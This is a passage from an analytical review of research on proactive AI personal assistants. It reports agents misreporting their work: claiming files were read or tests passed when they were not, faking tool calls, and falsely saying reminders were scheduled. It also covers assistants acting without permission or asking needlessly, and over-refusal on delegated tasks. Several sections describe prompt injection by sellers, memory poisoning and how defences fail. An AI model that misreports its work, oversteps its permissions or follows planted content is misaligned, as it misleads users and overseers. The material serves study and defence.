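Many of the errors came from too much caution. When the user had delegated a task completely, the models failed to make a valid attempt 77.2% of the time, and even Opus 5 failed 46.0% of the time. HALO's annotators, by contrast, mostly objected to executions that went too far. Permission is given differently in the two tests, so an assistant that never acted without asking would do much better on HALO than on the other test.

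An assistant's behavior depends on its harness as well as its model. When Oh and colleagues moved Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw, an open-source harness, its task capability rose by 4.6 points and its temporal allocation by 21.1, but its depth agreement fell by 3.8. A developer who looked only at finished tasks would have missed that drop.

The main runs had the models' reasoning switched off, which probably lowered some of the scores. The researchers therefore tested GPT 5.6 Sol in Codex with increasing amounts of reasoning. Its task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its depth agreement stayed between 51.2% and 53.9%. More reasoning seems to help much more with doing the work than with judging how far to go without asking. Newer models, such as the Opus 5.5 used in Claude Duet, may do better at both.

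The scoring for temporal allocation is stricter than it looks, because an assistant that found the suit today and left the hotel until tomorrow would score zero unless it mentioned the hotel. Across all the combinations, the models picked the right urgent task 44.3% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 10.8% of the time.

### What the AI judges overlooked

The AI judges gave Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, although it chose the wrong depth in nearly half its tasks. Over all the runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. If developers used such judges to select or train assistants, they would mostly reward competence, and an assistant that did good work without permission might score very well.

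The judges weren't necessarily wrong to give high marks for competence and ease of understanding, since an assistant can have both while ignoring instructions. Many of the mismatches were also needless questions, which a user might forgive. But the overall trust rating also covers reliability and confidence in the assistant's future behaviour, and ignoring an instruction should lower both.

### Thirty people read a week of logs

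People reacted much more strongly. Oh and colleagues recruited 30 regular users of language models, 24 of them students. They read logs of simulated weeks, including the language learner's, and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant's work was always correct and varied only in depth.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes went against them, and rose by 1.27 when it returned to respecting them. In the sequence where the assistant behaved well, broke the rule and behaved well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated its last action as appropriate (4.71).

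The way the study presented the breach may partly explain the size of the fall. In the language example, the user repeats the rule the day before the assistant breaks it, and participants read in the summary that the assistant acted without asking. A real user might not notice an extra calendar entry for days. The participants' own calendars were also not affected, and they read the whole week in about an hour, which is too short to show whether months of good behaviour would repair the damage.

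The study also asked participants to choose between good work and respect for the user's wishes. When the user wanted to approve things first, one assistant asked but left out a detail, while the other got everything right but didn't ask. Participants chose the one that asked in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated the task, one assistant went ahead but left out a detail, while the other got everything right but asked needlessly. Participants chose the one that went ahead in only 15.0% of comparisons.

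An assistant that is unsure whether it has permission should ask, because an unnecessary question is a lesser fault than acting without permission. But it can ask too often. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it to stop.

### Help now or help overnight

In the study, participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was doing. They accepted help 97.8% of the time when the assistant did the work while the user slept and the user had to correct it in the morning. This suggests that people prefer flawed help at a convenient time to correct help that interrupts them.

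But the two figures come from different questions. The appendix compares the same help at the two times and reports a rise of 67.7 percentage points, which puts acceptance of the overnight version at about 94.4%. The 97.8% figure comes from asking participants whether they would use the imperfect result or make the material themselves from scratch. By that point the work already exists, so it's not surprising that nearly everyone would use it. The 67.7-point difference (95% confidence interval 52.2 to 82.2) better measures the effect of timing.

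The offer of immediate help was also particularly bad. In one scenario, the user is finishing an urgent job application that needs 8 points of a limited AI allowance. The assistant offers to use 6 of the remaining 10 points on a write-up for a different application, so the user would have to finish the urgent one by hand. Most people would refuse that even if they didn't mind being interrupted.

In a fairer comparison, where the immediate help took ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, 64.4% of responses still favoured the overnight version. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that nobody can correct an assistant that goes in the wrong direction at night.

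These results support letting an assistant prepare things without asking, as long as it uses spare computing capacity and waits until morning to show them, but they don't support letting it carry out its suggestions without asking. For example, a user might welcome a list of suit shops in the morning but be much less happy to find that the assistant had already signed a rental agreement.

### What Dots, Muse and Duet ask about

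The three main consumer products combine standing rules with approval of individual actions.

- Dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what dots can do on their own and can set preferences through Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. For payments, Ortiz describes Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps, which OpenAI documents separately, include one that makes it ask even before reading and another that lets it read freely.
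- Muse. Meta requires approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail or completing a purchase, according to PPC Land. A user can also let Muse read email without letting it send any. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* has a weaker wording, that such actions "can require explicit approval", which leaves open whether a user can switch the requirement off.
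- Claude Duet. Anthropic says that Duet checks with the user before it acts on their behalf. It also says that the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode approves Duet's actions. Approval can therefore mean a yes from a person or a yes from a program.

With these settings, Muse could find the wedding invitation and a suit, but it would have to ask before emailing the shop or paying. Asking at those points is sensible, since emails reach other people and payments spend the user's money. The language learner's calendar entry does neither, so a list of sensitive actions would probably not include it, and the learner would have to rely on their own rule and on the assistant following it.

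### Approving without reading

Each request for approval makes the user less likely to read the next one, so asking more often may not be safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or change a file. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

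Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, but let through six that testers had rejected.

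Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the experiment has clear weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no real consequences, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that number, the 89% is hard to judge, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

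Data from real use support the same conclusion but are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

People do read some requests. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for changes, but even these show that the user has looked at the plan. In the wedding example, one request that lists the suit, its price and the cancellation deadline would be more likely to get a real decision than separate requests to open the shop's page, enter a size and fill in a form. The approval should then cover only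 what was on the list, as it does in Proactivity-Gym.

It is unclear how quickly users of Dots or Muse would tire of such requests. A personal assistant might ask five times a day, whereas a coding agent can ask fifty times in an afternoon, and the decline Anthropic reported occurred within single sessions. A payment request is also easier to understand than a shell command.

A classifier is harder to use for unrequested help than for coding. Auto mode checks, among other things, whether an action fits what the user asked for. When a developer asks Claude to fix a bug, the classifier can compare each command with that request. A user who has received a wedding invitation hasn't asked for anything, so the classifier can use only standing rules and general ideas about harm. Adding a review session to the user's own calendar is neither destructive nor irreversible, so the classifier would need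 access to the learner's instruction in order to block it. Anthropic's published tests cover dangerous commands and hostile instructions, so they don't show how often the classifier would block such a session.

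## Reporting back and checking the result

A user who asks for a list of suit shops can check that it covers the right city, weekend and size. When the assistant starts a task on its own, the user first hears of it after it is done and has no request to compare the result with. The assistant therefore has to explain in its report why it did the work as well as what resulted, and the user has to judge both.

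### What the report should contain

A user needs to know five things about work they didn't ask for: why the assistant began, what it read (and sent to anyone else), what it changed, what failed, and what still needs approval. A bad report on the suit search leaves out nearly all of this:

> Your suit for the wedding is sorted! The best rental in Chicago is $80, and it's ready for you.

"Ready for you" implies a reservation that doesn't exist, and "best" implies a complete search. A user who has already borrowed a suit also can't see which guess led to the work. A better report might read:

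> You opened an invitation to a wedding in Chicago on 14 June, and I'm guessing that you need a suit. I read the invitation, your size from an old order, and two shops' websites, and I sent Google the search "suit rental Chicago". At 9:10 a.m., I found a 44 long at each shop, for $70 and $80. A third shop's page didn't load, and I didn't check the dress code. I changed nothing, and neither suit is on hold. It's up to you whether to reserve one.

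GUMBO could easily fill in the first line because it stores the observations and reasoning behind each proposition. But people don't always want to read what software has inferred about them. One participant in the trial, who would have hidden even true propositions about their abilities, said, "Just show me the suggestions." The report can usually mention the invitation and leave out the user's finances. It should include an inference if correcting it would change the result, as with the guess about needing a suit.

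A complete log would be a poor substitute for such a report. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded web tasks and found that the agents took about 12 steps per task, only about three of which helped to verify the answer. Most of the others were page loading, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

### Wrong, unfinished or unwanted

GUMBO falsely reported that it had scheduled reminders for a participant who wanted to watch a college sports game discreetly during working hours. If GUMBO had reported that it couldn't access the computer's notifications, he could have set an alarm. The false report was worse than no help because it gave him a reason not to set one.

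This is a different failure from doing the work badly, or from doing it well for someone who didn't want it:

| Failure | With the reminders | With the suit | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong work | They go off an hour late | The shops are in the wrong city | Checking the result |
| Unfinished work reported as finished | They don't exist | The report mentions a reservation that nobody made | The record of actions |
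| Correct work nobody wanted | He has decided to skip the game | A brother is lending the user a suit | Asking the user |

*MCAIR* (2026) gives a formal definition of the middle case. Let *x* be the task, *τ* the record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. The function *φ*_exec is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The function *φ*_report is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when

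$$\phi_{\text{report}}(x,R) > \phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau)$$

For the reminders, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If GUMBO had reported that it couldn't schedule anything, both sides would be 0, which counts as an honest failure.

The definition assumes that *x* is the user's instruction. When the help is unrequested, *x* has to be the assistant's own suggestion instead. A report can then be faithful to a task the user never wanted, and comparing the report with the records won't reveal this.

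### The case for reviewing afterwards

If an assistant works in a sandbox, one can argue that it doesn't need the user's agreement in advance, because the user can review the result and throw it away. The argument has four premises:

1. Nothing has left the sandbox.
2. The report is accurate.
3. The user can detect errors in the result.
4. Rejecting the result costs little.

If all four are true, an unwanted suit search costs the user a glance and a click.

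The first is already false for GUMBO's suit search, because rejecting the list of shops doesn't undo the query. The other three depend on how models write and how people read.

### Is the report accurate?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before release. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Its account of these incomplete reviews was usually misleading:

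| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

When the assistant falsely reported that its work was complete, it missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% when it touched every file. It missed even more (76.8%) when it reported a gap, but users would at least know to look further.

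The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Even a simple task, such as searching three shops, may still end in a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found more of these claims on easier tasks, where agents said they were finished after exploring very little. On AppWorld, a test that uses simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. When one of these agents fails at a personal errand, it will therefore usually tell the user that it succeeded.

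Reports from real use are similar. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Brevity alone is not a fault, but some claims were unsupported. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them.

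They also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. The correlation was 0.55, and the relationship held after they controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. GUMBO's reminders fit this pattern because the plan was to schedule them and the report described that plan, but one example can't show that this was the cause.

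A subtler error is to treat a partial result as proof of a larger one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counted 56 claims of this kind. In one, an agent said a program would start normally, although the agent's test did not involve the program's actual services. An assistant would make the same mistake if it saw a suit on a shop's website and reported it as available for the wedding weekend.

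Having an agent check its own work is of limited help. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents tried to verify a complete solution 99.5% of the time, but many errors survived, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those they correctly detected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence against the mistake, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

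A second model may not be a strict checker either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported 99 sampled claims. The model accepted 67% of them, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. One possible reason, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, is that AI judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished.

Ordinary software could write the factual lines of the report directly from the record of actions. If no tool had scheduled a reminder, the line for changes would read "nothing", even if the model would have reported one. The record has to distinguish between carrying out an action and achieving its purpose. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a design that does this. In that design, a tick means only that the computer carried out a click or keystroke as asked, and the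 system captures the window 0.8 seconds later so that the model can check the effect. A click on "Reserve" could get a tick even if the next page showed "Sold out".

The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

With these precautions, a developer could make the lines about actions and changes accurate. But software can't derive a claim like "this is the cheapest suit" from a log in the same way, so the user still has to check the result.

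### Can the user detect errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on checking an agent's completed tasks. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a browser, runs code and handles files inside a container. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

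In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Magentic-UI showed them its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final answer, and they could step in at any time. The final result was still wrong in many of the completed attempts:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
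| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes, and the log wrongly reported that all three items were in the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two items. For the aquarium passes, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and none of the three who noticed arrived at the right answer.

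The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Similarly, the steps of a suit search, such as finding shops, filtering by size and sorting by price, can look reasonable even if the agent typed in the wrong city.

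For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. The baseline was close to Magentic-UI's usual display, with the text log, screenshots and final answer. The new version marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick for it.

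Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. One task was to find the worst-rated Ted Danson series on Amazon Prime Video that had run for more than one season. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per task.

| Measure | Baseline | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
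| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

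Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new interface and became more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate. The evidence for the time saving is weak, since both intervals for time include zero. Only the last interval in the table excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That result is also the most worrying, because it means the better-organised report made people surer of wrong answers.

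The accuracy figures are even less encouraging than they look, because the new interface doesn't seem to have helped participants catch more wrong answers. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, and got 35 right with the baseline and 37 right with the new one. From the average confidence scores, we can work out how many judgements fell into each group and infer that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra right judgements with the new interface were both on correct answers that participants had rejected with the baseline.

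A study of twelve people from one company can show that a problem exists and how people reason when it happens, but not how common it is. Even if the 24 judgements were independent, catching 13 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 72%. The study is also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The participants knew about agents, had been told to check the answers and had nothing else to do, so someone who sees a card about suits between two meetings will probably check less carefully. But the researchers preferred tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, and a suit's price is easier to check than the ratings of everything Ted Danson has been in.

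Showing the evidence itself may work better than describing it. Zhang and colleagues' system reopens the pages an agent relied on, with its search terms and filters still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. In their study, 14 people saw the agent's answers and then had to submit the correct ones. Correct submissions took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds with ordinary source links. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 with ordinary links, a difference too small to establish that accuracy improved. One of the agent's mistakes was to search in Highland Park instead of Detroit. If an assistant looked for suits in the wrong city, the reopened page would show that city in the search box.

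Programmers also miss errors that show no obvious signs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied checks, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

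People were more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, a user who becomes careful after getting a bad list of suits on Monday could lose that caution after a good restaurant suggestion on Tuesday.

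Review can work well in other settings. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician checking such a note usually knows what happened in the appointment, while someone reading about an unrequested suit search has no memory of the work. Even clinicians have trouble noticing omissions, which is a good reason for the suit report to mention the page that didn't load and the dress code the assistant didn't check.

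### Does rejecting the result cost little?

Discarding the suit list takes one click, but the user has to read it first. Doctors have had the same problem with AI-drafted replies to patients. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Much of this research used GPT-4, so drafts from newer models may need fewer edits, but doctors still have to read them.

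A finished draft can also influence people who edit it rather than reject it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. Good AI drafts cut their working time by more than half, but they could miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that AI-written abstracts still differed measurably from human-written ones after people edited them.

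Distrust of AI may not protect people from this influence. In another experiment with abstracts, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people's trust in AI and familiarity with it had little effect on how much they edited.

A list of rental shops could steer the user in a similar way. Someone comparing two rental prices might not think of borrowing a suit or buying one second-hand. The studies above are about editing text, so they don't show how strong this effect would be here. A less complete result probably leaves more room for the user's own ideas. GUMBO correctly inferred that one participant in its trial enjoyed planning trips, and it offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a full itinerary. The participant liked that it "didn't try to redo the whole thing".

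### When a later review is enough

Reviewing an assistant's work after it finishes is a reasonable safeguard when the user's next step would expose a mistake anyway. If the assistant lists suits to rent, for example, the user still has to deal with the shop, which will correct a wrong price or size before the user pays. The assistant can therefore prepare the list without asking, provided that the search reveals nothing sensitive.

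The safeguard is much weaker when approval is the last step. Suppose the assistant adds $80 for a suit rental to a copy of the user's travel budget and asks to update the original. If the rental costs $180, the user may not find out until the money is spent. The request should therefore show the old total, the new total and the shop's page with the price highlighted, so the user can check the figure before accepting it.

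## Suggestions planted by hostile content

A user can check a suit's price against the shop's page, but it is harder to notice that a stranger influenced which shop the assistant suggested, or whether it suggested one.

In the GUM email study, one participant had received a phishing email, and GUM took its subject to be one of the participant's own interests. The participant reported that the resulting proposition had "a decently high confidence rating" but "wasn't accurate at all". The sender probably didn't intend to influence GUM, but Shaikh and colleagues point out that somebody could write such messages deliberately to manipulate the user model, which would affect every application that relies on it.

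The high confidence is not very surprising. GUM's model is prompted to rate how much evidence supports a proposition, and a phishing email contains plenty of evidence, all written by the phisher. If the email imitates the user's bank and GUMBO suggests updating the account details, the user gets the phisher's request from software they trust.

### No request to compare with

Prompt injection means placing text in content that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Chatbots are also vulnerable, for example when a user asks for a summary of a malicious web page, but that user has chosen the page and the task. GUMBO reads whatever appears on the screen, so anyone who can send the user an email or buy an advertisement can affect what it infers about the user, and therefore what it proposes and does. *PerceptFence* treats malicious screen content as the central threat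 to screen-sharing assistants.

A defence can also check an agent's actions against the user's request. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a monitor for prompt injection, counts any task beyond the one the user set as a sign of an attack. *SnapGuard* (2026), which deals with agents that browse by screenshot, defines a malicious action as one that departs from the user's original instruction. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent starts shopping for suits, either test should catch it. But GUMBO acts without a request, so its legitimate search for suits would fail the same tests.

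The assistant also cannot ignore what other people write. The friend wrote the wedding invitation, and without it the assistant would have no reason to look for a suit.

### Beliefs that outlast the page

GUM retrieves old propositions whenever they match new activity, so a false one can influence suggestions long after the user has deleted the email it came from. More recent designs have the same weakness, including Shao and colleagues' Coco, whose Observer combines the current screen with a long-term memory of the user's preferences and recurring tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, notes that writing untrusted content to memory turns an attack on a single run into a lasting problem.

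Repetition could strengthen a false belief, because GUM may raise its confidence sharply when it merges similar propositions. It might count the same advertisement, seen on five websites, as five pieces of evidence.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about a user, then started new conversations without the documents. When the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. If a later conversation was on a related subject, the software retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time. The memory then affected the assistant's behaviour in 42% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. It rarely had any effect on unrelated subjects, so a false belief about suit shops would do little until the user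 needed a suit.

Newer models may be harder to fool this way, because those documents contained instructions that a model can learn to refuse. But Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found that an attacker doesn't need instructions. When plain false statements made up 1.2% of an assistant's stored memories, its accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test missed all 360 false statements. Recognising a false statement usually requires knowing the truth from another source.

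Shaikh and colleagues suggest a spam filter for GUMs. It would probably stop some phishing emails, but it would have difficulty catching an ordinary-looking message that gives the wrong dress code.

### "Who Is Your Agent Serving?"

An attacker may be able to influence an assistant's recommendations without making false statements about a product. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies a seller who controls only the content about its own product. The seller knows nothing about the user and can't change the product's public facts or the assistant's tools and permissions. It adds instructions to its content to influence which product the assistant recommends, how the assistant relates the product to the user's needs, and what further help the assistant offers.

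Suppose one shop rents a suit for $70 and another rents a similar one for $80. The assistant has the user's size and budget, which the second shop lacks. Under that shop's influence, the assistant might report that the $80 suit comes in a 44 long and fits the budget, and offer to draft a message reserving it. The report would be accurate, but a user who accepted the offer would pay $10 more than necessary.

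Wang and colleagues tested the attack in PARE and two other research environments: TGL, which first decides whether the assistant should wake up at all, and ProPerSim, which retrieves memories of earlier interactions. In each of 144 cases, the assistant could recommend one of three products, and a simulated user made the final decision. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements. The table shows how often users chose it with GPT-5 as the assistant, averaged over six models playing the user:

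| Environment | Neutral content | Content with the seller's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In some cases, the seller's product was worse than its rivals in both quality and price. No simulated user chose it when the content was neutral. When the content included the instructions, simulated users chose it in 12.5% to 89.6% of these cases, depending on the environment and the model playing the user.

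Much of the persuasion came from what the assistant knew about the user. In PARE, with GPT-5 playing both roles, instructions that only promoted the product raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling the assistant to connect the product with the user's circumstances raised the share to 79.9%. When the assistant offered further help without those personal reasons, the share was 34.0%. A better user model would therefore help the seller as well as the user.

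These percentages don't predict how real people would behave, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. The attack also raised the seller's share with five other assistants, though by less on average (27 to 33 points). Wang and colleagues adapted known types of injection because they wanted to study what happens after an injection works.

The attack was much less successful when users had good reasons to refuse. In 25 longer conversations about requests such as taking on unpaid work, the number of users who agreed to everything rose from two to six with GPT-5 in both roles. It didn't rise when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. But when one user refused to let a company publish a private thank-you message, the assistant asked the user to reconsider before accepting the refusal.

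Wang and colleagues tested no defences, so the evidence on those has to come from other work.

### What sandboxes, read-only access and approval can stop

A sandbox can stop a malicious page from making the assistant delete files or pay a deposit, but it can't keep a biased recommendation from reaching the user, because the recommendation is part of the assistant's report, which has to leave the sandbox.

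Keeping the observation stage read-only has the same limitation. PARE's assistant can only read until the user accepts a proposal, yet the seller's instructions had their largest effect at that stage. The restriction is still worth having because it prevents a web page from triggering an order directly.

An assistant that can't change the user's apps may still write to its own memory, as GUMBO does whenever it adds a proposition. *PerceptFence* therefore proposes separate controls on what an assistant may observe, retain and say. An assistant could then use a shop's page for today's search without storing the shop's claims about itself. But the evidence that separate controls help is thin. The tests used synthetic content, and the controls on memory and output added no measurable protection beyond the filter on what the model sees.

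User approval protects better against a weak recommendation than a well-argued one. When the seller's instructions only promoted the product, GPT-5's simulated users in PARE chose a rival product 25.7% of the time, although the assistant hardly ever recommended one. When the assistant gave them personal reasons for its recommendation, that fell to 4.9%.

The user needs to know where such a recommendation came from to judge it, but a link to the shop's page may not be enough. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on websites, includes some that human visitors can't see. Text that a browser never displays won't appear in GUMBO's screenshots, but GUMBO's web search might pick it up.

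A comparison would be more useful than a link. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that checks whether a memory influenced an answer by removing the memory and generating the answer again. GUMBO could similarly rank the shops a second time using only price, size and dates. If the $70 suit came first in that ranking, the card should show it next to the $80 one. Nobody appears to have tried this against the attack in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, but it would take little extra computing.

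### Tracking the source of each proposition

GUM could use its stored observations to trace the participant's supposed interest back to the phishing email. To prevent the mistake, it would also have to give less weight to evidence from unknown senders.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a rule for doing this. Each statement gets a reliability *r*, which is the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for how confident its wording sounds. The wording can't be trusted by itself, because false statements in an authoritative style scored 0.96. If there are only two possibilities, a statement changes the odds that it is true as follows:

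$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

A statement with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. One with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies them by 0.25, so repeating it lowers the odds further. In Singh's simulation, 50 false statements from a source with a reliability score of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted statements. They always succeeded against systems that accepted the newest, most frequent or most confidently worded statement. The protection failed once the source's score rose above about 0.55.

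The same arithmetic also works against true statements. Suppose the friend emails that the wedding has moved to 21 June, and the assistant gives outside emails a score of 0.3. The message multiplies the odds of the new date by 0.43, which raises the probability the assistant assigns to the old one. In Singh's tests, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source with that score.

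Karunanidhi had a similar problem with a system that ranks memories partly by source. Its default setting gave no measurable protection. A much stronger setting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted content was harmless, but accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

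The assistant also has to keep source labels attached to text through each step of processing. In Singh's tests, false statements always succeeded when they came through a trusted tool and inherited its trust score. GUMBO is at risk of this because one vision model transcribes the whole screen. If all of that text is labeled "screen", an advertisement gets the same trust as a message the user typed. The assistant would need to record who wrote each piece of text, which is easier with an email account than with a screenshot.

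Wording propositions more carefully would also help. For example, "An email says the user has an account at this bank" is safer than "The user has an account at this bank" because it is true even if the email is fake.

### Confirming inferences that seem out of character

Shaikh and colleagues suggest that a GUM could ask the user about anything that seems out of character, but they have not tested this. The assistant in *CAPTURE* does something close to it. When a new statement conflicts with what it believes, it can accept the statement, limit it to one context, ask the user, or set it aside for about two weeks to see whether other evidence supports it. Hossain and colleagues compared it with a simple filter that accepts changes only from the user's own messages:

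| | Source filter | *CAPTURE* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, overall | 20.0% | 11.5% |
| Instructions in outside content | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Planted text that the user pasted into the chat | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Genuine changes the assistant followed | 74.1% | 83.5% |

The simple filter is slightly better against outside content but does badly when users paste in text someone else wrote. *CAPTURE* loses its overall security advantage when attackers adapt to it, though it still follows more genuine changes. The tests used synthetic conversations rather than screen recordings, so the results may not apply to GUMBO.

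Telling the model to distrust outside content is also unreliable. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, one set of optimised instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to those instructions succeeded 64.6% of the time. The same instructions stopped every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A check for out-of-character inferences would miss many attacks, because a planted belief can be ordinary. For example, the belief that a doctoral student prefers a particular budget suit shop would not seem out of character. The check might also trigger a question about a real change, such as a sudden interest in formal wear.

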